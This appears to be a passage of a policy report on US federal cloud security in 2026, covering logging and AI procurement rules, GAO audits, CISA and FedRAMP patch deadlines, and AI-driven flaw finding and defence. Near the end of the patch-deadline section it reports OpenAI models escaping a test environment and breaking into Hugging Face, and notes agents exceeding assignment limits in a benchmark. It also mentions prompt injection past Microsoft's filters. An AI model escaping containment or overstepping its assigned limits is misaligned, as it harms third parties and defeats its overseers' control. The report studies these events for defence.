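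The memorandum is inconsistent about how long agencies must keep logs searchable. It requires six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones, but it sets deadlines for reaching the first three of its four maturity levels, and the third requires only three months of searchable logs. An agency at that level could not immediately search logs from the first half of the six-month chatbot leak, though it could still retrieve them from slower storage. The minimum requirements also don't specifically mention the questions people ask an AI model or its answers. Without logs of these, the benefits agency might learn which records the chatbot opened but not what made it open them.

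The deadlines run from the publication of CISA's technical guide, which *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) dates to 20 August. Agencies therefore have until 18 December to reach the first level, which requires half of a system's equipment and software to produce the required logs, and until 6 July 2027 to reach the third, which requires 90 percent.

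A third set of rules covers buying AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also known as M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025, and to older ones when they are renewed. It requires several terms that affect security:

- The seller can't use an agency's non-public inputs, or the model's answers, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.
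- It can keep agency data only when it reasonably needs the data to do the contracted work.
- The agency must be able to test the system regularly, with test data the seller can't see.

OMB only encourages agencies to make sellers meet performance standards before switching to a new version of a model. A new version of the chatbot's model might follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored.

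M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, if they are widely available to the public and have substantial uses besides AI. A word processor with spelling correction clearly qualifies. An assistant that an agency buys separately for its AI features probably doesn't, but this is less clear when the provider adds the assistant to software the agency already has. The agency might then get a tool that can search all its files but isn't covered by any of the contract terms listed above.

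### How well agencies do their part

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. GAO checked whether each agency monitored its systems continuously, had plans for handling incidents, and had an agreement that defined how the provider should perform. Only three of the eight systems, two at Transportation and one at State, fully met all three requirements.

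Veterans Affairs provided no evidence that it collected or reviewed the provider's audit logs for either of its systems, although its own policy requires this. When GAO asked about incident testing, officials said the provider owned and ran the systems and that its documents could not be handed over. For one system, the department offered websites with general service terms instead of an agreement. The Small Business Administration's incident plan was unsigned. The State Department said a reorganisation had moved the teams responsible for its weaker system.

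GAO chose these agencies partly at random from a short list and says the results don't represent the whole government. It also judged agencies by the documents they produced, so an agency was marked down for an unsigned plan even though it might respond well to an attack. Missing logs are a more serious problem than an unsigned plan, as the Commerce Department found after the Storm-0558 breach.

GAO found similar gaps in 2023, when it tested four other agencies, the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury, against six practices. None fully followed all six on every system. GAO made 35 recommendations, and nine were still unfinished in April 2026. Of the eight agencies in the two reviews, only Transportation met every requirement that GAO tested.

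### Who should answer for unsafe default settings

Critics of shared responsibility say it lets providers blame customers for settings that were unsafe when the customers received them. CISA's directive gives this criticism some support. In it, CISA attributes intrusions to badly configured cloud security and lists 51 settings that agencies must check in Microsoft's product. If a hundred agencies each check all 51, they make 5,100 decisions, although the right answer is usually the same for every agency. Microsoft could make most of those decisions once for all agencies, and may already have done so for some.

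Providers can reply that they don't know what each customer needs, and that a stricter default may stop something important. If Microsoft blocked outdated login methods everywhere, it might cut off the benefits agency's 1990s payment program. CISA partly accepts this, since it lets agencies keep exceptions for operational reasons. Microsoft also distinguished its own duties from its customers' when it said the ConnectWise campaign had not exploited a vulnerability in its systems.

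The criticism is fair for settings where nearly every customer needs the same thing. Audit logs are the best example, because Microsoft charged extra for some of them until the 2023 breach. CISA's guidance for technology companies calls for good logs at no extra cost, according to Potomac Officers Club's *CISA and Microsoft have provided federal civilian executive branch agencies*. Candice Ling, a senior vice president at Microsoft Federal, said the company recognised the importance of advanced logging. The defence works better for the chatbot, because only the agency and the firm it hired could say which records the chatbot needed, and they could not have learned this from a default setting.

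A provider could still make the mistake harder to overlook, for example by making broad access expire after 30 days unless an administrator renews it. The firm could still have run its quick test, and the agency would have had to reconsider the access before most of the records leaked.

### What contracts say about notice and liability

M-25-22 sets no deadline for a seller to report a breach, a gap that GSA's new AI clause partly fills. The draft that GSA (2026) published for comment in June required notice of an incident within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup. It also limited foreign control of the AI systems. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the main contractor had to pass the duties on to model developers and others who might have no contract with the government. That would give the benefits agency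 some leverage over a developer it had never dealt with.

GSA issued the clause on 1 October as a "deviation", which lets it use the new terms before completing formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes industry groups had requested. Some details of the June draft may therefore have changed.

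The draft also left large gaps. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it covered only GSA contracts under which a language model would process government data, and it had an exception for embedded AI much like OMB's. It would have covered the chatbot if the agency had hired the firm through GSA, but probably not ConnectWise's backup tool. Also, 72 hours is too long to help much during a three-hour attack.

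Outside such contracts, companies have more freedom to stay quiet about security incidents. The Atlantic Council brief says they can refuse to acknowledge an incident when no rule requires them to, and cites Oracle's handling of one in 2025 as an example. A 2022 law was supposed to introduce the country's first mandatory incident reporting for critical infrastructure, but by March 2026 the government had delayed the final rule until May.

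Less is public about who pays for a leak. Commercial cloud contracts commonly cap a provider's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the benefits agency pays $400,000 a year for the model service and a leak costs it $5 million in investigations, letters and help for claimants, such a cap would leave the agency bearing at least $4.6 million, even if the provider caused the whole leak. In the chatbot example, the agency could probably recover nothing from the provider, because the agency had approved the access itself. It might have a claim against the small firm, if the firm could afford to pay.

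Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions a cap on contractors' liability for decommissioning a system. It also mentions that contractors would get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end a contract for cause.

Many agencies also require little of providers in their ordinary cloud contracts. In 2024, GAO found that 11 of the 24 largest agencies had no guidance requiring clear performance measures in agreements with providers, and 17 had none requiring a plan for what happens when a provider falls short. Twelve of GAO's 17 recommendations from that review were still unfinished in April 2026. The government's main purchasing regulation still doesn't define cloud computing, and officials at 15 agencies told GAO that its outdated rules had hindered them from buying cloud services.

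## Can providers fix flaws as fast as AI finds them?

In the spring of 2026, an AI model was finding flaws in Microsoft's software faster than the company's engineers could fix them. Microsoft is the only large cloud provider whose internal discussions of the problem have become public. Since that spring, it has released fixes in record numbers, but it declined to say how many of the spring's flaws it has repaired. From 7 December 2026, new federal rules give agencies and cloud providers only days to deal with the most dangerous flaws.

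### Finding, repairing and installing

To fix a flaw, someone has to find it, the software's maker has to write a repair, and whoever runs the software has to install it. An attacker who knows about the flaw can use it until the repair is installed. Releasing a repair can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to see what changed. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive to civilian agencies, warns that AI may shorten the time between a repair's release and the first attacks.

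A provider can fix a flaw in a hosted service for every customer before telling anyone about it, as Microsoft did with Entra. Agencies that run their own copy of a program often learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers.

The repair may also be incomplete, even when the provider has had well over a month to make it. Researchers revealed a SharePoint flaw at a hacking competition in May 2025, and Microsoft's patch of 8 July didn't fully fix it. Attackers then targeted around 100 organisations over one weekend, according to a Reuters timeline in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025). Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July. By then, breaches had been reported at federal and state agencies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025).

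### What Microsoft found with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Microsoft (2026) welcomed the access as a way to better protect its customers.

ProPublica later used a recording and internal documents to describe a mid-May meeting of dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers. The model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint in April, and even more in the first half of May. Microsoft's critical category includes flaws that let malicious software spread by itself, while important ones could expose or alter users' data.

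A manager said the engineers were in "a mad dash". They were working towards 31 May, by which time they expected the rest of the world to have caught up. The SharePoint group planned to fix the critical bugs first, start on the important ones in August and then move on to about 300 moderate ones. Microsoft had also found hundreds of critical or important bugs in products such as Microsoft 365, Teams and Copilot, and had not fixed most of them by mid-May.

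AI didn't create all of this backlog. ProPublica reports that Microsoft's security response centre was understaffed for years, and former employees said the company preferred to put its best engineers on new products that earn money. Microsoft says it has invested heavily in people and in AI tools that sort incoming reports. It also played down the 31 May deadline, saying attackers have long been quick to exploit new flaws.

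Microsoft now repairs flaws much faster. Its monthly releases fixed more than 200 in June and more than 600 in July, both records at the time. The October release fixed over 1,400, more than Microsoft had fixed in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Microsoft attributed the volume to language models.

But these totals don't show whether Microsoft is catching up, because it hasn't published how many new flaws it finds each month. If its tools found 1,000 in October, 1,400 repairs would have cut the backlog by 400, but if they found 2,000, the backlog would have grown by 600.

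Less is known about the other large clouds, because neither AWS nor Google appears to have published a count of the flaws found in its own. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, but that total covers many kinds of software. It said the work of checking, disclosing and patching them now limited progress. A short public list wouldn't prove that a provider had few flaws, since providers can fix many of them on their own servers without announcing it.

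### How many flaws attackers use

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) counts more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but finds that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

This is a good reason to repair some flaws before others. It is less reassuring about the overall danger, because the total number of flaws has doubled while the share exploited has held steady. That means about twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 so far in 2026. The figure leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. Some attacks also come years after a flaw is known. In August 2026, CISA added flaws from 2015 and 2019 to its list of exploited flaws, according to ComplianceHub.

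Defenders also have to guess which flaws attackers will choose. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker can chain four minor flaws into a serious one. Claude Mythos Preview can build such chains. Microsoft replied that it has long considered chaining when it assesses flaws, and that AI is making it rethink how it treats lower-severity flaws.

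A severity label alone can mislead. Microsoft fixed at least 600 flaws in July, and hackers were already using one of the seven rated low or moderate. Microsoft may have fixed that flaw because of the attacks, so these figures don't show what share of minor flaws are dangerous.

### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA (2026) issued its directive on 10 June. It replaced two older directives, one on systems connected to the internet and one on known exploited flaws. The second of these had applied the same clock to every flaw on CISA's list, wherever the affected machine was. The new patch window, the time allowed for fixing a flaw, depends on four questions:

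- Can strangers reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker get total control of the machine or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for each recorded flaw, so an agency mainly has to know which of its machines are exposed. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations:

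| Flaw | Exposed, can be automated | Exposed, can't be automated | Not exposed, can be automated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, total control | 3 days + check | 3 days + check | 3 days + check | 14 days |
| Known attacks, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| No known attacks, total control | 3 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next upgrade |
| No known attacks, partial control | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade |

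"Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an intruder got in before the repair. An agency doesn't always have to install a repair within the three days. It can instead disable the vulnerable software or take it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The directive exempts national security systems and some defence and intelligence systems.

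Agencies have until 7 December to start meeting these deadlines, but CISA has already set some short ones. On Tuesday 27 October, it gave agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Even three days is much longer than the three hours some attackers have needed to take control of a cloud tenant. Patching would also have done little to stop the ConnectWise intrusions, because the attackers logged in with valid credentials.

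### How the directive reaches cloud services

The directive covers cloud services that handle agency information, whether or not FedRAMP has certified them. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) stresses that each agency remains responsible for compliance, even though only the provider can repair the service. The directive doesn't bind contractors directly. Agencies therefore have to review their contracts to make sure suppliers can meet the deadlines, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

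Under FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*, the programme collects answers from certified providers and passes them to agencies. Without this arrangement, fifty agencies questioning the same forty providers would send 2,000 requests. Agencies still have to question uncertified providers themselves. These can include a company whose government product is certified, if the agency uses an uncertified commercial version.

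FedRAMP also moved the compulsory date for its own rules on flaws from a planned June 2027 to 7 December 2026 because of CISA's directive (FedRAMP, 2026). Most services on its older route rely on monthly scans, which FedRAMP called "insufficient". Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

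### How FedRAMP sets a provider's deadline

A provider must judge how likely a flaw is to be exploitable, whether data from the internet can reach it, and how badly an attack could affect agencies. The second test is broader than CISA's question about exposure, because a database with no direct internet connection can still have an internet-reachable flaw, for example if it is vulnerable to SQL injection through a web form.

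The provider rates the possible harm from N0, practically none, to N5, a debilitating effect on more than one agency. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) gives these deadlines for Class C, the class for services used across a whole agency:

| Possible harm | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
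| N5: debilitating for several agencies | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4: debilitating for one, or disruptive for several | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3: disruptive for one | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2: narrow effects | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The shortest deadline is 12 hours for Class D, which covers the most critical services, and four days for Class B. In older federal risk ratings, each agency considered only its own losses. The N-rating partly fills that gap, because a flaw that could disrupt several agencies gets a shorter deadline than one that could disrupt only one.

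The provider's deadline is counted from when it finishes evaluating the flaw. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) allows five days for this evaluation in Class C and two in Class D. By the deadline, the provider has to reduce the possible harm to a lower rating. It can do this through what FedRAMP calls mitigation, which makes a flaw less dangerous, instead of remediation, which removes it.

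### Evidence that gives a provider more time

A provider can extend its deadline in several ways. If it filters out harmful requests before they reach the vulnerable program, the flaw no longer counts as internet-reachable. If it can show that an attack would need conditions that don't occur in normal use, the flaw is classed as "not likely exploitable", which extends the deadline for an N4 flaw in Class C from four days to 64. *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026), a security vendor's commentary published by Federal News Network, also describes evidence as a way to get more time.

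The provider must still assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence to the contrary. FedRAMP also advises it to consider how a flaw might combine with others, which is the danger Nguyen described. Once attackers are known to be using a flaw, the provider should remove it by CISA's date, even if it has already blocked the attack.

But the provider makes these judgments about its own service and has an interest in the longer deadline. FedRAMP agrees that most flaws found by scanners aren't likely to be exploitable, and says reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against a provider's certification. But FedRAMP has only about two dozen staff, so it can probably check only a few of these judgments before something goes wrong.

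Microsoft's plan for SharePoint shows how much the deadline depends on this judgment. The plan left April's important bugs until August, a wait of at least three months. That would meet the Class C deadline for N3 flaws that attackers aren't likely to exploit, but the deadline would be 16 days if attackers were likely to exploit them over the internet. An engineering manager at the May meeting said that many of the bugs were exploitable.

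The rules could also cover prompt injection, since FedRAMP counts any weakness as a vulnerability, even one without an official number. A provider that couldn't fully mitigate prompt injection within 192 days would then have to list it as an "accepted vulnerability" and explain why. FedRAMP doesn't mention this case, so providers may interpret the rules differently.

### One flaw under both sets of rules

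Suppose a program that receives claimants' medical files has a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take total control of the server by uploading a specially made file. A script can do this automatically. Nobody has seen an attack yet. The program's maker announces the flaw and releases a fix on a Monday.

If the benefits agency runs the program on its own server, it has three days to fix the flaw under CISA's table, or from Monday until Thursday. If a Class C provider runs the program for thirty agencies, it has until Saturday to evaluate the flaw. If it then rates the flaw N5, it has two more days, so it could finish the following Monday, four days after the agency's deadline.

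FedRAMP says CISA has confirmed that providers who follow its rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations, and it tells them to move much faster than the limits. That may well be what happens, but the limits themselves allow the hosted service more time. New facts would change the deadlines as follows:

| New fact | Agency's own server | Hosted service, Class C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 2 days after evaluation |
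| A filter blocks the harmful files | 3 days | 4 days after evaluation |
| The server comes off the public internet | 60 days | 4 days after evaluation |
| The attack needs rare conditions and can't be automated | 14 days | 16 days after evaluation |
| Attackers start using the flaw | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | CISA's date, even if a filter works |

The filter helps the provider because FedRAMP considers whether the harmful file can reach the flaw. It does not help the agency, because CISA considers whether strangers can reach the machine. FedRAMP's approach encourages providers to protect systems quickly while engineers write a proper repair, but it is riskier if the filter is poor. The EchoLeak attack, for example, got past two of Microsoft's filters.

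### The dispute over feasible deadlines

At a conference on 23 July 2026, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, addressed companies that say they don't have the resources to deal with a known, exploitable flaw on the internet within days. "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," he said, adding that they shouldn't sell software to anyone, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026).

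Waterman pointed to an incident that OpenAI had explained that week. During a test of hacking ability, several of its models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a closed environment, then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and more unknown flaws. The incident supports the case for speed, but deadlines help only after a defender knows about a flaw. To stop attacks that use unknown flaws, a provider has to find the flaws first or notice the intrusion.

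Waterman also argued that companies fall behind partly because they separate compliance staff from product engineers. That may be true of large companies, but a firm with six engineers has the simpler problem of finding someone who can write and test a fix on any given weekend. Strict deadlines could push small firms out of the market or onto the big clouds, which would increase the concentration that makes a single flaw so damaging.

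Waterman announced no penalties, and FedRAMP may find it hard to carry out its threat of revocation in March. FedRAMP approved GCC High despite serious doubts because agencies already depended on the service, and the same pressure would apply to any widely used service that missed the new requirements.

Hurried repairs can also break a service. Suppose a provider installs 50 updates a month and each has a 0.2 percent chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage that month is about 10 percent. If less testing raises the risk to 0.5 percent per update, the monthly chance rises to about 22 percent. An outage on a shared platform could stop work at all fifty agencies. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch.

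A provider can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it for a few customers first and waiting for problems. With a two-day deadline, it can wait perhaps a few hours, which may not be long enough to reveal a fault in a monthly payment run. Blocking the attack first and repairing the program later is often safer, and FedRAMP's rules allow it.

The assessment company Coalfire reports in *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* that critics also fear providers will rush to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure. The wording of the rules gives this fear some support, because providers "must" evaluate and report flaws but only "should" meet the repair deadlines. A provider that misses a deadline and explains the delay may therefore still be following the rules.

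### What the compliance data show

There are no public figures yet on how many agencies or providers can meet the new deadlines. Older data on organisations in general isn't encouraging. According to Verizon figures cited by Tenable, which sells tools for managing flaws, organisations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, when they fixed 38 percent.

FedRAMP has evidence that some providers respond slowly. In July 2026 it sent an emergency test message to the security contact of each certified service. Some providers never answered, even after four more emails and requests through their agency customers. FedRAMP gave them until 4 August to submit a corrective plan or face revocation (FedRAMP, 2026). These providers are unlikely to deal with a flaw in two days if they don't read urgent email for a week.

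On 10 November, FedRAMP announced that it would use another such test to ask providers how far along they were in moving to the new rules. The answers will be self-reported and will not measure how quickly providers fix flaws.

Providers must now send reports at least monthly that state when they found and evaluated each flaw, when they reduced the danger and whether the work is overdue. These reports should provide better data than Microsoft's public totals, because agencies could use them to compare the number of flaws a provider finds with the number it fixes. But the rules let providers decide whether to disclose flaws publicly, so outsiders may never see the comparison.

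The reports will also depend on how often providers check the state of their machines. Newer Class C services must do this every three days. Services on the older route, which include the underlying clouds of AWS, Microsoft and Google, have to do it only once a month.

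## How have providers changed identity, detection and access to AI models?

Since 2023, cloud providers have made their own login systems harder to break into and have begun selling AI agents that investigate attacks on customers. But in the best-documented cloud intrusions of autumn 2026, attackers used credentials belonging to customers and their suppliers, which most of the providers' internal changes don't protect. Microsoft has published far more figures on its progress than AWS or Google, so any comparison between them is uneven.

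### Microsoft's changes to logins and keys

Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative in late 2023, after the Storm-0558 breach. The programme covers the company's own staff, code and networks. TechTarget reported the first set of figures in 2024, and Microsoft has published updates since, including one from about April 2025, one from November 2025 and one from July 2026:

| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
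|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | | 92% of staff accounts | 99.6% of staff and devices | 99.97% of user-device pairs |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 | | | 1.4 million |
| Inactive tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million | | |

Microsoft changed what it counted between reports, so the login percentages can't be compared exactly. A phishing-resistant login is tied to a device or physical key, so a fake website can't collect a password or code and reuse it.

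Progress on the programme as a whole looks slower. In April 2025, SecurityWeek reported that five of its 28 objectives were near completion and that Microsoft had made significant progress on 11 others. In July 2026, Microsoft counted six objectives at or near their targets and 12 others with significant progress. The combined total had risen from 16 to 18 in fifteen months. The later objectives may be harder, or Microsoft may have raised its targets.

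Microsoft moved its signing keys into protected hardware in its public and government clouds. It also gave its developers a standard kit for checking login tokens, the step that had failed in the Storm-0558 breach. By about April 2025, this kit checked 90 percent of Entra tokens for Microsoft's own applications. A single kit gives engineers one piece of code to examine and repair instead of dozens, but a mistake in it could affect nearly every application at once.

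### Accounts that belong to programs

Phishing-resistant logins do little for application identities, because a backup program can't touch a security key at two in the morning. Microsoft has three main remedies for these accounts:

- It removes applications nobody uses. This would have closed Midnight Blizzard's route into its email, but the 1.4 million applications it removed were its own. The benefits agency has to find its own forgotten programs.
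- It searches its code for working secrets. By November 2025 it had found and dealt with 99.5 percent of them, by its own count. If there were 10,000 such secrets (an invented number), 50 would remain, and an intruder may need only one.
- It offers managed identities, for which the cloud creates and replaces the credentials itself. Programmers then have no secret to paste into public code. Microsoft now promotes these identities for AI agents too, with limits on what each agent can reach.

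Customers can turn on Baseline Security Mode, a free set of stricter Microsoft 365 defaults that blocks some older, weaker settings. Microsoft has also made a second login step compulsory in more places. Consent rules, which decide who can approve a new application, depend more on the customer or, for civilian agencies, on CISA's directive.

Comparable figures with dates are harder to find for AWS and Google. The best public evidence on their identity systems is still the Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 comparison, which found their handling of keys and tokens better than Microsoft's. The comparison doesn't show how well AWS or Google manages old applications or leaked secrets today.

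### How automated detection works

Older detection systems look for signatures, which are known signs of an attack such as a particular malicious file. Newer ones learn what is normal for each account, such as the addresses a backup tool usually logs in from, and raise an alert when activity differs. Microsoft added more than 100 detections to its own systems in the year to July 2026, for a total of over 350, and is shifting them towards the newer method.

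Microsoft Perception, which went on general sale in November 2026, adds AI agents that work through the resulting alerts. As Microsoft (2026) describes it, the process has four steps:

1. A suspicious event triggers a playbook, a prepared set of tasks, before any person has opened the alert.
2. A triage agent decides whether the alert is a real threat and explains its reasoning.
3. For serious cases, a second agent searches logins, email, devices and cloud records, including activity that raised no alert. It then puts together a timeline and a list of what the intruder reached.
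4. It recommends a response, such as cutting off an account. Staff approve critical actions.

Microsoft says the triage agent can handle about 80 percent of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its main security product. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent's verdicts are right or how much sooner staff stop an attack.

Suppose the benefits agency gets 1,000 alerts a day, and a person takes six minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 hours, so a small team ignores most of them. If AI agents take 800 of the alerts, people have 20 hours of checking left, plus the time to check whatever the agents pass on.

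False alarms matter more if the system can cut off accounts by itself. If nearly all of those 800 alerts are harmless and the agents mistake 1 percent of the harmless ones for attacks, they would wrongly cut off about eight accounts a day, on most days without stopping any intruder. An error rate of 0.1 percent would still mean about 24 wrong blocks a month. If one in a hundred of these cut off a program that the payment run needs, payments would be at risk roughly every four months.

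Requiring a person's approval avoids most of this harm but gives up much of the speed. The next table assumes that the agents take ten minutes to investigate and that an automatic block takes one minute, though both figures are guesses. One attack takes three hours, as in some ARTEX intrusions, and the other takes five minutes, as in the theft from Azure Key Vault.

| Arrangement | Attack that takes three hours | Attack that takes five minutes |
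|---|---|---|
| Staff read alerts at 9 a.m. | Stopped one time in eight | Almost never stopped |
| Agents investigate, staff approve at 9 a.m. | Stopped about one time in eight | Almost never stopped |
| Agents investigate, someone on call approves within 30 minutes | Stopped | Too late |
| Automatic block | Stopped | Perhaps partly stopped |

An agency that buys the agents but keeps its old working hours gets little extra protection at night. It needs somebody on call, or a list of accounts that the system can cut off without human approval.

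Microsoft illustrates faster attacks with a phishing kit called EvilTokens. A campaign using it took about 14 days in 2025, while comparable activity more recently took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. These are two selected cases, and they describe only attackers. A buyer would find a matching figure for defenders much more useful, such as the average time to cut off a stolen account before and after an agency adopted Perception.

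### AI tools that look for weaknesses

The clearest case of a new defensive tool reaching government cloud regions is Microsoft's MDASH, which uses teams of AI agents to find flaws in source code and test whether an attacker could exploit them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, reported in September that select agencies and partners could try a preview, but it was not yet a service that any agency could buy.

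Inside Microsoft, a larger system combines MDASH's scans with information about logins, networks and running programs to find flaws that are dangerous only in combination. For example, a claims website might accept unusual files, run under an account with too many permissions, and have an open route to the medical records. A reviewer who checked each flaw separately might let all three pass. Microsoft says its engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of the system's findings, which suggests that they spend little time on false alarms. The figure doesn't measure how many flaws the system missed.

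When Microsoft launched its Perception security platform, four agents for defenders and one for reconnaissance were generally available, but integrations and a feature called vulnerability shielding were still in preview, according to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026). The launch came a month after the ConnectWise attack, so Perception could not have been a standard defence against it.

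The most informative test so far covers Perception's agent for attacking websites with their owners' permission. Incalmo, an independent research lab, designed the benchmark, but Microsoft (2026) ran the comparison and published the results. The full benchmark has 175 tasks based on 30 open-source web applications, to which Incalmo added new flaws so that an agent couldn't succeed by remembering old ones.

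Microsoft's agent solved 31.0 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, solved 15.2 percent. Both used GPT-5.5, so the difference came from the software around the model. That is a real advantage for Microsoft, especially since Codex had fewer restrictions, but the comparison left out Codex Security and Daybreak Red Team, the OpenAI products closer to this kind of work. Microsoft's agent also failed more than two thirds of the tasks, so finding no flaws in the benefits agency's website would be poor evidence that the site is safe.

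The benchmark also tested whether agents stayed within the limits of their assignment. Microsoft's agent passed 91 percent of these tests, compared with 50 percent for a simpler baseline. A 9 percent failure rate is still worrying on a live system that pays two million people, and AI models entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. An agency would be wise to run such an agent on a copy of its website first.

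*Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes another use of Perception, in which it reads an article about a new threat, checks whether the customer is exposed, writes detections and ranks the repairs. This could save a small agency days of work after each warning. It can't help the first victims, because somebody has to discover the attack and write the article first.

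### Limits on who can use powerful models

Developers and cloud providers can restrict attackers' use of AI by releasing a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. They can also check who a customer is before selling access, block dangerous requests, and close the accounts of people who misuse a model. A cloud provider that hosts the model is well placed to check customers' identities because it already has their contract and billing details.

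The newest restrictions concern cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They had also restricted access to their own findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The companies did not say how many harmful requests such safeguards stop.

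Each kind of restriction has a way round it:

- ARTEX users whom one developer blocks can switch to another model. If they choose an open model, whose weights anyone can download, they can run it privately, and nobody is there to refuse a request or close an account.
- Customer checks fail when the customer is genuine but the user isn't. An attacker can buy access from a reseller. Intruders who stole program credentials in autumn 2026 also abused their victims' Azure AI services, and any check on those customers would have found a real organisation.
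- Account removal takes time. If a developer needs a day to notice the misuse, an agent that takes over a tenant in three hours has already finished with its first victims.
- Attackers and authorised testers often make the same requests. A rule strict enough to stop ARTEX could also stop the benefits agency's contractor from testing its website.

Restricted release is probably the most useful of these, because it gives defenders a head start on repairs. The length of that head start depends on rivals the developer doesn't control. The joint statement says that "American labs are not the only research labs".

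### Why encryption is changing early

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies reported their findings to the government and say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) has not named the affected systems, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the problem is.

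The remedy is to move sooner to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods based on different mathematics. Governments had already planned the move because a large quantum computer could break many older methods. An intruder can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, which matters for medical records that stay sensitive for decades. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use the newer methods.

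In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the newer methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. This is a good argument for hybrid encryption, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

Providers are at different stages:

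| Provider | In use | Planned | Government regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Hybrid protection for connections to its main storage, key and secrets services | Newer methods alone, with no date | Already in GovCloud for these services |
| Google | Hybrid protection for connections to its main service addresses | Defence against recorded traffic by the end of 2027, signatures by the end of 2028 | No separate date announced |
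| Microsoft | Newer methods available on its major platforms | Critical products and services by 2029 | No separate date announced |

AWS gives the most precise account of what reaches agencies, listing a status for each service. Google's schedule leaves its identity and permissions service until 2028 (Mascellino, 2026, *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum security in the first half of 2027, so an agency's AI supplier may be ready well before its cloud provider.

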